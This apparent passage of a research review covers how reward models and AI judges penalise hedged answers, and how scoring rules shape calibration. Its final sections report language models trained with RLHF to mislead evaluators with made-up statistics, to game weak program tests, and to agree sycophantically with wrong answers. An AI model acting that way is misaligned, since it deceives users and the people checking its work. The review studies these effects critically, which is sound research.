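1. Take several hundred questions and put a hedged and a plain version of the same answer through the reward model.
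2. Average the activations for the hedged answers, average those for the plain answers, and subtract the second average from the first. Scaled to a length of one, the difference is a direction, p, that represents hedging.
3. For any new answer with activations h, measure how far h extends along p and subtract that part: h_new = h − (p · h)p.
4. Calculate the score from h_new instead of h.

Suppose the list had only two numbers, and the score was the second minus the first. If plain answers averaged (1, 3) and hedged answers (5, 3), the hedging direction would be the first number. A right answer might then be (1, 7) when plain, scoring 6, and (5, 7) when hedged, scoring 2. The repair sets the first number to zero in both, so both score 7. In a real reward model, the direction mixes many numbers, and removing it also removes anything else that lies along it.

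This repair works only if the model represents hedging mostly along one direction in its activations. To check, Fein and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell hedged answers from plain ones by their activations. The classifiers scored between 0.81 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the researchers removed a single direction, new classifiers scored between 0.52 and 0.56. The same kind of repair failed on the models' tendency to favour answers that agree with the user, because it reduced agreement when users were right as well as when they were wrong, or caused other problems.

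The repair worked well for hedges. The average loss of accuracy from hedging a right answer fell from 22.6 points to about zero, and no model lost more than 1.8 points. Hedged wrong answers beat plain ones 46% to 70% of the time, depending on the model, and only the OpenAssistant model remained below half.

### What the repaired models favour

The repaired models still distinguish between hedged and plain answers. Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether a model had ranked the right answer above the wrong one, then compared the plain and hedged versions of the right answer. The table shows how often the plain version scored higher, again as a simple average over the four question sets.

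| Reward model | Ranked the answers correctly: before → after repair | Ranked them incorrectly: before → after repair |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 70% → 59% | 54% → 40% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 99% → 63% | 91% → 39% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 97% → 68% | 92% → 48% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 95% → 72% | 74% → 33% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 98% → 65% | 94% → 39% |

After the repair, every model tended to choose the plain version when it had ranked the answers correctly and the hedged version when it hadn't. After a wrong ranking, Skywork Qwen 8B chose the hedged version only slightly more often than the plain one, and in mathematics it chose the plain version 61% of the time.

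Fein and colleagues say that the model's true uncertainty now affects how strongly it favours a hedge. This is good behaviour for a rater without an answer key. If a reward model wrongly ranks Nouadhibou above Nouakchott as the capital of Mauritania, it makes sense for it to prefer a hedged "Nouakchott" to a confident one. But the preference follows the reward model's ranking rather than the truth, so a language model trained on these scores could be rewarded more for hedging a right answer because the reward model ranked that answer too low.

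The repair probably didn't create this sensitivity. Before the repair, the Skywork models chose the plain version more than 90% of the time whichever way they had ranked the answers, so any difference would have been hard to see. They may already have had a modest preference for hedging doubtful answers, hidden by a larger penalty on every hedge.

The repair didn't noticeably harm the models' other judgments. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at about 70%. But the repair did change the scores. In one Skywork model, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank from 20.2 points to 5.2. Training can depend on the size of a score as well as on the ranking, so a developer using the repaired model might have to rescale its scores.

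Fein and colleagues used the phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" both to find the direction and in their main tests. To see whether the repair affects other wording, they looked at 257 comparisons on RewardBench 2 in which it had changed the verdict. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each answer expressed, from 1 to 10. The answers that won after the repair averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for those that had won before. The repair therefore affects other wording too, but neither group of answers expressed much doubt. The researchers didn't train a language model on the repaired scores, so we don't know whether doing so would make it hedge more appropriately.

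They also tried the repair on a version of the test by Leng and colleagues that used the labels "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers. For each right answer, they noted which confidence label earned the highest score, then checked whether higher labels went with the questions that the reward model had answered correctly. Before the repair, the correlation ranged from zero for the OpenAssistant model to 0.35 for Skywork Llama, where 1 would be perfect. Removing the directions for the labels raised Skywork Qwen 8B's correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 but cut Skywork Llama's from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing only half of each direction left Skywork Llama's correlation intact, so full removal had evidently discarded useful information along with the bias.

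### AI judges with the right answer in view

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tests AI judges on a benchmark called EMBER. It contains 2,000 answers to factual questions, half from GPT-4 and half from Newbing, a chatbot in Microsoft's search engine. Each answer has plain, strengthened and hedged versions. The added phrases come from the 20 most common strengtheners and 20 most common hedges that Zhou and colleagues had found, and the more common ones appear more often.

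Five AI judges saw each question with a reference answer and marked the chatbot's answer correct or incorrect. The table shows how many of GPT-4's answers they marked correct.

| Judge | Right answers accepted: plain | Right answers accepted: strengthened | Right answers accepted: hedged | Wrong answers accepted: plain → hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% → 12.8% |
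| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% → 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% → 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% → 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% → 11.4% |

Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the right answers when they were hedged. It also caught many more wrong answers, because hedging made it stricter with all answers without making it better at telling right from wrong. Since 844 of these 1,000 answers were right, its overall accuracy fell from about 87% to 54%. The human judges described earlier were almost equally accurate on hedged and plain answers.

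Some of the hedges may have looked like refusals. One answer in the benchmark begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then names a character and an actor. EMBER's judges, unlike SimpleQA's, couldn't mark an answer as not attempted. A judge that read the opening as a refusal would have had to mark the answer incorrect, even if it matched the reference.

How much a judge penalized hedging also depended on which chatbot wrote the answer. On Newbing's correct answers, hedging lowered Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate from 92.4% to 66.6%, a much smaller drop than on GPT-4's correct answers. It lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate on Newbing's correct answers from 88.9% to 82.3%.

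The benchmark's creators conclude that larger judges are less sensitive to markers, and the two Llama models fit this well. Among OpenAI's models, though, GPT-4o was much harsher on hedged answers than the older GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo was slightly more lenient towards hedged answers than towards plain ones. All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores shouldn't be taken as estimates for the judges developers use in 2026.

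### Choosing between two answers

Developers who use AI judges to produce preference data often ask them to compare two answers, and EMBER has 823 items that test this. Each has an instruction, such as converting 5 seconds to milliseconds, with one right answer and one wrong answer. The researchers added hedges or strengtheners to one or both answers. The judges had to pick the right answer and saw each pair in both orders, in case they favoured the first or second position. The table shows how often they chose correctly.

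| Judge | Both plain | Only the right answer strengthened | Only the right answer hedged | Only the wrong answer hedged | Both hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 67.4% | 46.8% | 94.1% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 83.3% | 72.0% | 95.5% | 87.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 70.4% | 58.0% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 89.8% | 86.3% | 94.9% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 96.2% | 93.1% |

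Every judge did worse when only the right answer was hedged and better when only the wrong one was. Llama-3-8B and three of the five reward models chose an unhedged wrong answer over a hedged right one more than half the time. GPT-4o lost only 5 points, compared with 19 when it scored GPT-4's answers one at a time. GPT-4 Turbo was lenient with hedges when scoring single answers but penalised them when comparing two. A judge that handles hedges well in one kind of task may therefore handle them badly in another.

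When both answers were hedged, accuracy stayed close to its level for two plain answers. Llama-3-8B still changed its choice in 22% of pairs, but the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. If every answer in a preference dataset were hedged, this judge would add noise to the data but wouldn't consistently push a model away from hedging, because that push comes from comparisons between hedged and plain answers.

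In another test, the researchers had Llama-3-70B compare GPT-4o's outputs with those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama-3-70B chose GPT-4o's outputs in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers hedged them.

The reversal is large, but not all of it is error. Both outputs could be correct in this test, and when they are, a judge has good reason to prefer "It's Nouakchott" to a version with a needless "I'm not sure". The ranking that Fein and colleagues propose would also favour the plain answer. The result is most worrying for anyone who uses such a judge to compare whole models, since a model that hedges could lose to a less capable one that doesn't.

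The researchers also tried different ways of prompting the judges. Some made them less sensitive to markers, but none fully solved the problem.

### Do they penalise doubt or any marker?

Like human raters, a reward model or judge could penalize doubt in particular or any remark about how sure the speaker is, and only a test that includes strengtheners can distinguish the two. In EMBER's comparisons between two answers, strengthening the right answer reduced every judge's accuracy by between a third and a half as much as hedging it did. Part of these judges' penalty on hedges could therefore be a penalty on any expression of certainty or doubt, with an extra penalty for doubt.

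How much judges penalize strengtheners relative to hedges varies by judge and task. When GPT-3.5 Turbo graded GPT-4's correct answers one at a time, strengtheners lowered its acceptance rate by 4.7 points and hedges by 5.2, so it seems to have penalized both kinds of marker. Llama-3-8B penalized hedges far more, with a drop of 47.2 points compared with 4.9 for strengtheners.

Some of the penalty on strengtheners may be for clumsy wording rather than for confidence. One strengthened answer in EMBER reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds," which sounds unnatural even though people had checked the items for naturalness.

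The test with confidence ratings by Leng and colleagues is good evidence of a bias against low confidence in particular, because every answer in it had a rating. It doesn't show whether the models score answers higher with a high rating or with none. The main test by Fein and colleagues compares hedged answers only with plain ones, so an unknown part of the 22.6-point loss could come from a penalty for any added remark. Scoring "I'm confident that the answer is ..." on the same questions would show how large that part is.

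A reward model that scores strong claims of certainty higher would train a language model to make more of them, while one that penalizes every marker of certainty or uncertainty would train it to drop both "I'm certain" and "I'm not sure". In both cases, users would lose the warning that an answer may be wrong.

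## When a rating scheme makes flagging uncertainty pay

Training a model to maximise a score encourages hedging only when hedging raises the score on average. That depends on how much a hedge lowers the score when the answer is right, how much it raises the score when the answer is wrong, and how likely the answer is to be right.

### The cost and the gain of a hedge

Let h be the score that a hedge loses on a right answer, g the score that it saves on a wrong one, and q the chance that the answer is right. Adding "I'm not sure, but I think" costs h with probability q and gains g with probability 1 − q, so hedging pays when

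(1 − q)g > qh

For positive g and h, this means q < g / (g + h).

Suppose a hedge lowers the score of a right answer by 0.1 points and raises the score of a wrong one by 0.3. Hedging then raises a model's average score when its chance of being right is below 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. If the model has a 60% chance of being right about Mauritania's capital, a hedge gains 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 points on average and loses 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the model should hedge. At 90%, the gain is 0.03 and the loss is 0.09, so it should answer plainly.

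The threshold depends only on the ratio of g to h. The ranking that Fein and colleagues propose, C ≥ C+U ≥ I+U ≥ I, rules out negative values of h and g but doesn't fix their sizes. With h = 0.3 and g = 0.003, the ranking still holds, but hedging raises the expected reward only when the answer has less than about a 1% chance of being correct. Training on a reward model that ranks all four answers properly could therefore still teach a language model to hide nearly all of its doubt.

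Taking another point off every wrong answer, hedged or plain, doesn't help either, because g and the threshold stay the same.

When g is negative, as it was for the five reward models that usually scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged one, hedging lowers the score whatever the value of q. With h = 0.1 and g = −0.3, for example, a hedge loses 0.1 points if the answer is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. A model that maximised this score would sound sure of everything, even if it could identify exactly which of its answers were guesses.

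### What the simple model leaves out

Real training differs from this simple model in several ways. Hedges vary in strength, and "I'm fairly sure" would have a different h and g from "I'm not sure, maybe". Training is also imperfect, and noise in the scores could easily hide the net 0.06 points that the hedge earns in the 60% example. An AI model can only hedge selectively if it has some sense of when q is low. If it can't tell its guesses from its solid answers, its best option is to hedge always or never, depending on its average accuracy.

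Raters who check only some answers can be worked into the sum. Say that a rater applies h = 0.1 and g = 0.3 whenever she checks an answer, and takes 0.1 points off every hedged answer that she doesn't check, because it sounds weak. The average cost on right answers is still 0.1, but the average gain on wrong ones shrinks:

| Share of answers checked | Average g | Hedging pays when q is below |
|---|---|---|
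| All | 0.3 | 75% |
| Half | 0.1 | 50% |
| A quarter | 0 | Never |

The figures are invented, but they show how a sensible rater in a hurry, like many of Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers, could give ratings that don't reward hedging.

### Grading only the claim

If a grader judges only the claim in a hedged answer, as SimpleQA's instructions require, h and g are both zero and hedging doesn't change the score.

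Judging correctness without regard to expressed doubt therefore removes the penalty for hedging but does not reward it. A model that hedged before this stage of training may continue to do so, but a slight pressure against it, such as a preference for short answers, would be enough to remove the hedges. *CalibraRL* (2026), which trains systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, starts from the same problem. It found wrong answers at many levels of confidence, including many above 0.8, and a reward for correctness alone gives all of these errors the same score.

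### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, makes a related argument about "I don't know". Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with chance q of being right earns q points on average, so it scores better than "I don't know" for any q above zero. OpenAI's 2025 post about the paper, which has the same title, gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it has no information about. A guessed date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" is certain to earn nothing.

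The paper's general proof assumes only that some answer would earn the point. At least one candidate answer must then have some chance of earning it, while "I don't know" has none.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade this way. In the tenth, WildBench, an AI judge scores answers from 1 to 10, but under its rubric "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

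OpenAI's post gives SimpleQA results for two of the company's models. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, the older model scores two points higher, though it made nearly three times as many errors.

The argument applies only partly to hedged answers. SimpleQA's grader ignores hedges, so right-or-wrong scoring there penalizes the model for declining to answer but not for hedging. But if a grader counts hedged answers as "not attempted", a hedge loses one point when the answer is right and saves nothing when it is wrong, so h = 1 and g = 0.

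Benchmark scores may influence training even when they aren't used as rewards. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version in *Nature*, argue that developers optimise for benchmarks indirectly by choosing data, architectures and algorithms partly on the basis of scores. This is plausible, but they don't measure how much of any model's guessing it explains. The link is more direct when developers use right-or-wrong grades as the reward, which MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* describes as the standard way to train reasoning models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that a reward favouring confidence and length over accuracy would push a model towards detailed fabrication.

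### Charging for errors

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer lose L points. Answering earns q − (1 − q)L on average, which is above zero when q > L / (1 + L). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence t, set this fraction equal to t and solve for the penalty:

L = t / (1 − t)

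A confidence threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% requires 3, and 90% requires 9. (The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, but that would put the threshold at 67%. The *Nature* version gives 3.) Graders can get the same effect without negative marks by giving 1 for a right answer, t for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, where t is the threshold. If t is 0.75, guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the guess has more than a 75% chance of being right.

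Exams have long used penalties like this, and Kalai and colleagues cite Indian entrance exams, American mathematics competitions and earlier versions of the SAT. They argue that tests should state the penalty in the question, and that established benchmarks should adopt this practice because separate hallucination tests get little attention. Stating the penalty matters because the confidence a model needs before answering depends on the stakes. If models aren't told this threshold, a cautious model does better under some penalties and a bold one under others. Stating it allows a single model to do well under all of them by answering whenever its chance of being right is above the threshold.

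In the *Nature* paper, researchers tested whether stated penalties would make a safeguard against errors look worthwhile. With the safeguard, a model answered each SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The table shows average scores without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
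|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard made every model look worse on ordinary accuracy but better with stated scoring, although the improvement in the middle column is partly due to the study's design. When the instructions said that errors carried no penalty, the researchers changed the safeguard so that it picked the better of the two answers and never declined.

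The models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose, but they still answered too often. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. A model that is told the scoring rules may still not estimate its chance of being right well enough to follow them.

### Where a hedged answer fits

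Kalai and colleagues sort responses into right, wrong and "I don't know", and they acknowledge that phrases such as "I would guess" need a finer scheme. One can be built by combining their penalty with h and g. Take a penalty of 1 for a plain wrong answer, and again let a hedge cost 0.1 on a right answer and save 0.3 on a wrong one. The average scores are:

| Chance of being right | "I don't know" | Hedged answer | Plain answer |
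|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | −0.22 | −0.40 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The model should decline below about 44%, hedge between 44% and 75%, and answer plainly above that.

The UltraFeedback honesty rubric gives a plain correct answer 5, a hedged correct answer 4, "I don't know" 3, a hedged wrong answer 2 and a plain wrong answer 1. This order is sensible, but hedging never scores better on average than both a plain answer and "I don't know". At a 40% chance of being right, the averages are 2.6 for the plain answer, 2.8 for the hedged one and 3 for "I don't know". At 60%, they are 3.4, 3.2 and 3, and at 50% all three tie. A model that maximised its score would therefore gain nothing by saying "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott". This holds for answers that are entirely right or entirely wrong. In a longer response, the rubric does reward a model for marking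 the doubtful details.

### Would users accept it?

Some objections to penalizing errors are commercial. *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*, a Slashdot post by sciencehabit, relays a report from the journal *Science* in which experts gave the proposal a mixed reception. The report suggests that users might leave ChatGPT if it said "I don't know" too often. "Fixing hallucinations would kill the product," said Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield.

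This is a prediction, and the report has no figures on how many users would leave. But Hosking and colleagues found that refusing to answer lowered quality scores more than any other fault, so raters may well bring the same dislike into training. If "I don't know" loses d points instead of scoring zero, and an error loses L points, answering gives a higher expected score when the probability of being right, q, satisfies q > (L − d) / (1 + L). With L = 3 and d = 1, the threshold drops from 75% to 50%. Developers could restore it to 75% by raising the error penalty to 7, but this would override their raters' preferences.

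The objection is weaker against hedged answers, which at least give the user something to look up. OpenAI's post recommends penalizing confident errors and giving partial credit for appropriate expressions of uncertainty, so a model could earn credit for a good hedge without refusing to answer.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident an answer must be. Training with a fixed penalty avoids the need to ask, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) argues that this gives the model the same attitude to risk for every user. The paper also notes that an earlier attempt to train with confidence thresholds stated in the prompt failed to make models behave differently at different thresholds.

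### Scoring stated confidence

A threshold sorts answers into only a few bands. To reward a model for saying exactly how sure it is, graders can use a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to someone who states their true confidence. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence, a number from 0 to 1, and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

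Suppose a model has a 0.7 chance of being right. If it says 0.7, its penalty is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 when it is right and 0.7² = 0.49 when it is wrong, an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it says 1.0, the penalty is 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, an average of 0.30. If it says 0.5, the average is 0.25. For a true chance q and a stated confidence s, the average penalty is q(1 − q) + (s − q)², which is lowest only when s equals q.

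Squaring the difference between confidence and outcome is essential. If graders penalized the unsquared difference, a model with a 70% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for saying 0.7 and 0.30 for saying 1.0, so it would do best by exaggerating its confidence.

The Brier score also has a loophole when a model chooses its own answers. A model could name an obviously wrong city, state zero confidence, and receive no penalty. Graders can close the loophole by also giving a point for a right answer. If a model's answer has probability q of being right and the model states q as its confidence, its expected score is then q − q(1 − q), or q², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. RLCR, a training method that MIT EECS describes, adds a Brier term to the reward for correctness this way.

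### What a rater would need

To apply the Brier score, a rater needs an answer key or the time to check whether the claim is true. She doesn't need to know how sure the model was, because misstating its confidence worsens its score over many answers. That makes the Brier score easier to apply than a standard such as the one in Anthropic's constitution, which requires comparing the wording with what the model knew.

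A rater also needs to decide what probability the wording conveys. If she reads "I think" as 60% and a plain statement as 100%, the Brier score gives h = 0.16 and g = 0.64, and the model should hedge when its confidence is below 80%. For a rater who reads "I think" as 30%, that threshold would be 65%. Players in the trivia game split almost evenly over whether to rely on "I think", so raters would have to agree on a scale beforehand or ask models to state percentages. Kalai and colleagues warn that stated percentages can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

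The rater would have to follow the rule even when it seems unfair. If Nouakchott is the right answer, a model that says it is 70% sure of it gets a penalty of 0.09, while a model that is guessing but claims to be certain gets none.

Finally, she would have to record the penalties themselves, because a choice between two answers doesn't show how much better one scored, and honest answers score better on average only when the size of each penalty counts. Suppose she compares many pairs like "I'm 70% sure it's Nouakchott" and "I'm certain it's Nouakchott", and always picks the answer with the lower Brier penalty. She picks "certain" whenever the city is right and "70% sure" whenever it is wrong. If the 70% is accurate, "certain" wins 70% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that can't tell which cities are right will score "certain" about 0.85 points higher. The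 penalty for "certain" is 0.51 higher when the city is wrong and only 0.09 lower when it is right, but the preference data give both cases the same weight.

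## How hedging changed in models trained on ratings

If ordinary preference data rewards certainty, models should hedge less after training on it. But a difference in hedging between the versions of a model before and after that training can have several causes, because developers usually make other changes too, such as adding new data or teaching the model to follow instructions.

Some researchers count hedges, some ask the model for a confidence score, and others use its probabilities to work out how strongly it favours an answer. These measures may give different results, because training could leave a model as unsure of an answer as before but stop it from hedging.

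### Hedges in GPT-3 and Llama 2

Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3: davinci, a base model trained only to predict text; text-davinci-002, fine-tuned on example answers; and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. They gave each model multiple-choice exam questions and instructed it, for example, to state its level of certainty. The first two versions used more phrases expressing uncertainty than certainty, and the RLHF version did the opposite. Meta's Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions.

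The two later GPT-3 versions make the better comparison, because both could follow an instruction to express certainty. A base model continues the text it is given, so its hedges may only reflect how people write about exam questions online. But OpenAI may have changed more than the training method between the two versions. The Llama 2 chat models went through both fine-tuning on example answers and RLHF, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

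Six of the nine finished assistants that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023 used significantly more strengtheners than weakeners. But Claude 2 was more balanced, and two smaller models, Llama 2 7B and Claude Instant, hedged more.

Most of these prompts asked for some expression of certainty. When the models got only the question, about 5% of their answers contained a marker. A typical user in 2023 would therefore have seen mostly plain statements, which players of the trivia game trusted almost as much as strengthened ones.

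Hosking and colleagues studied the tone of whole answers by instructing models to be cautious or assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat got higher assertiveness ratings than other models with similar quality ratings. Meta had trained it with RLHF on a large amount of preference data, so the researchers suggest that such training may raise assertiveness more than quality. But they had no earlier version of Llama 2 to compare it with, and the other models came from different developers and differed in size and training data. The researchers call their evidence preliminary. Command 52B was the least assertive model relative to its quality. It was made by Cohere, where two of the three researchers worked.

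### Stated confidence before and after

Leng and colleagues asked two open models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10, before and after training on preferences. One was a Llama 3 model trained with PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, and the other was Tulu 2, trained directly on preference data. On common-sense questions, both models gave a range of scores before this training and mostly high scores after it. Unlike the Llama 2 comparison, these comparisons don't include the effect of the earlier fine-tuning on example answers.

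A model can become more confident without becoming worse calibrated, because training can also make it more accurate. Leng and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model and a Mistral model with PPO, then tested them on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Calibration error fell in 13 of the 24 comparisons and rose in 11, although they describe calibration as worse after PPO. It fell in nine of the 12 comparisons for Llama 3 and rose in eight of the 12 for Mistral, where every increase was less than 0.02.

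The results on school mathematics show how this can happen. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 55% before PPO to 74% after, and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence equaled its accuracy plus its calibration error, which comes to 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after. In that case, its calibration error fell because its accuracy rose while its stated confidence stayed near 100%.

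Another of their training runs gives better evidence of harm. The researchers added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts and kept the ordinary reward model, which preferred answers with high confidence scores even when the answers were bad. The table shows the results for Llama 3 on professional exams in medicine, law, accounting and psychology, with step-by-step reasoning. The last column again rests on the assumption that the model is overconfident at every confidence level.

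| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 42% | 0.46 | 89% |
| After ordinary PPO | 46% | 0.43 | 89% |
| After PPO with confidence requests | 43% | 0.55 | 98% |

Ordinary PPO barely changed the model's stated confidence on these exams. When the training prompts asked for a confidence score, the reward model's preference for high scores could affect what the model learned. In that run, the model's stated confidence rose by about nine points, while its accuracy rose by only one. Both runs started from the same model and used the same reward model, so the requests for confidence scores are the likely cause. Ordinary conversations rarely include such requests, so this bias probably affects most training less.

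### Confidence that the model doesn't put into words

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence without asking for it, by reading off the probability it gives to each letter in a multiple-choice test. In the best-known comparison of this kind, from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, these probabilities matched the model's accuracy well before post-training and less well after it. Leng and colleagues cite the report among studies that found models overconfident after RLHF, possibly because RLHF concentrates probability on fewer answers. But post-training includes more than RLHF, and the comparison did not measure how often GPT-4 hedged.

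Calibration can also improve from one generation of models to the next. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

Letter probabilities don't exist for open questions, where a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) instead sampled many responses to each question and used the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. They tested models from several families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, but finished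 assistants weren't.

Their explanation starts with how base models learn. Suppose a model gives its answers a 70% probability on questions where they are right 60% of the time. It would predict text better if it lowered that probability, so training to predict text tends to correct the mismatch. Rewarding answers that raters prefer doesn't apply the same correction.

However, base models, which aren't trained on ratings, also lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step before answering. The researchers argue that a model is well calibrated only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. That is hard when the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't done yet. Many current assistants reason at length before they answer, so they might be poorly calibrated even if developers stopped using ratings.

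### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

Raters may also favour answers that agree with them, and training on their choices can make a model sycophantic, meaning it tells users what they want to hear. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, April 2026) tested whether rewarding such agreement harms calibration.

Sahoo fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model. The first, a control, was trained on correct answers to 3,000 trivia questions. The second was trained on the same questions with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several replies to each prompt and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. Its prompts suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model agreed. Agreeing earned 1 point, disagreeing lost 1, and a reply that did neither earned 0.2. Sahoo calls replies in this last group hedging, though the group includes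 any reply that avoids taking a side. Words such as "definitely" and "absolutely" could add up to half a point.

All three versions then answered 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions. The table gives their overall calibration error and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group of answers.

| Version | Calibration error | Largest gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.097 | 0.199 | 55.6% |
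| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.213 | 53.9% |
| Rewarded for agreeing | 0.103 | 0.223 | 54.9% |

The model rewarded for agreeing had the highest calibration error, but it was only 0.006 higher than the starting model's. If the training had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large 38% of the time (p = 0.38). The difference from the control was no clearer (p = 0.41). Calibration didn't collapse, and Sahoo uses "collapse" in the title to describe where the trend might lead with more training.

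The experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Sahoo estimates that detecting a difference this small would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. The training was also short, and it started from a model that was already resistant, correcting the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. That model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show what such a reward would do to a base model.

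The choice of measure is a bigger problem for studying hedging. Sahoo calculated calibration from the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D. This measure might not have detected a change if the model had started putting "definitely" in every reply, as the second reward encouraged.

### Wrong answers that convince people

A model can also become more misleading without changing how often it hedges, if it gets better at arguing for wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF has this effect. They trained a Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer. They could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long (somewhat under 4,000 words), which is more than most people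 can read in that time. In a second task, programming students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

| Task and reward used in training | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Passages, reward model trained on general chatbot votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 points |
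| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, though the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The programming reward came from a few easy tests, like those the students usually used to check programs, rather than from raters. The trained model learned to write faulty programs that passed these tests.

On the passages, the trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one of the paper's examples, the original and trained models' answers both begin with "I think Answer B is right." The original model's answer continues with a loose argument, while the trained model's adds made-up economic statistics, which persuaded an evaluator. Counting hedges would not have revealed this change, because the hedge is the same in both answers. Wen and colleagues didn't measure hedging,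 and this is only one example.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that major bugs may explain many of the findings. During training on the passages, the code cut the text so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the right answer. The model could still learn to be persuasive from those examples, even though it couldn't learn to answer them correctly.

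Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three setups, which paired the passages with the general reward model. When they used a newer Llama model and made the setup slightly more realistic, the misleading behaviour disappeared. When they also fixed the main bugs, RLHF appeared to make the answers much more accurate. They don't dispute the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports that Wen defends the original setup as realistic.

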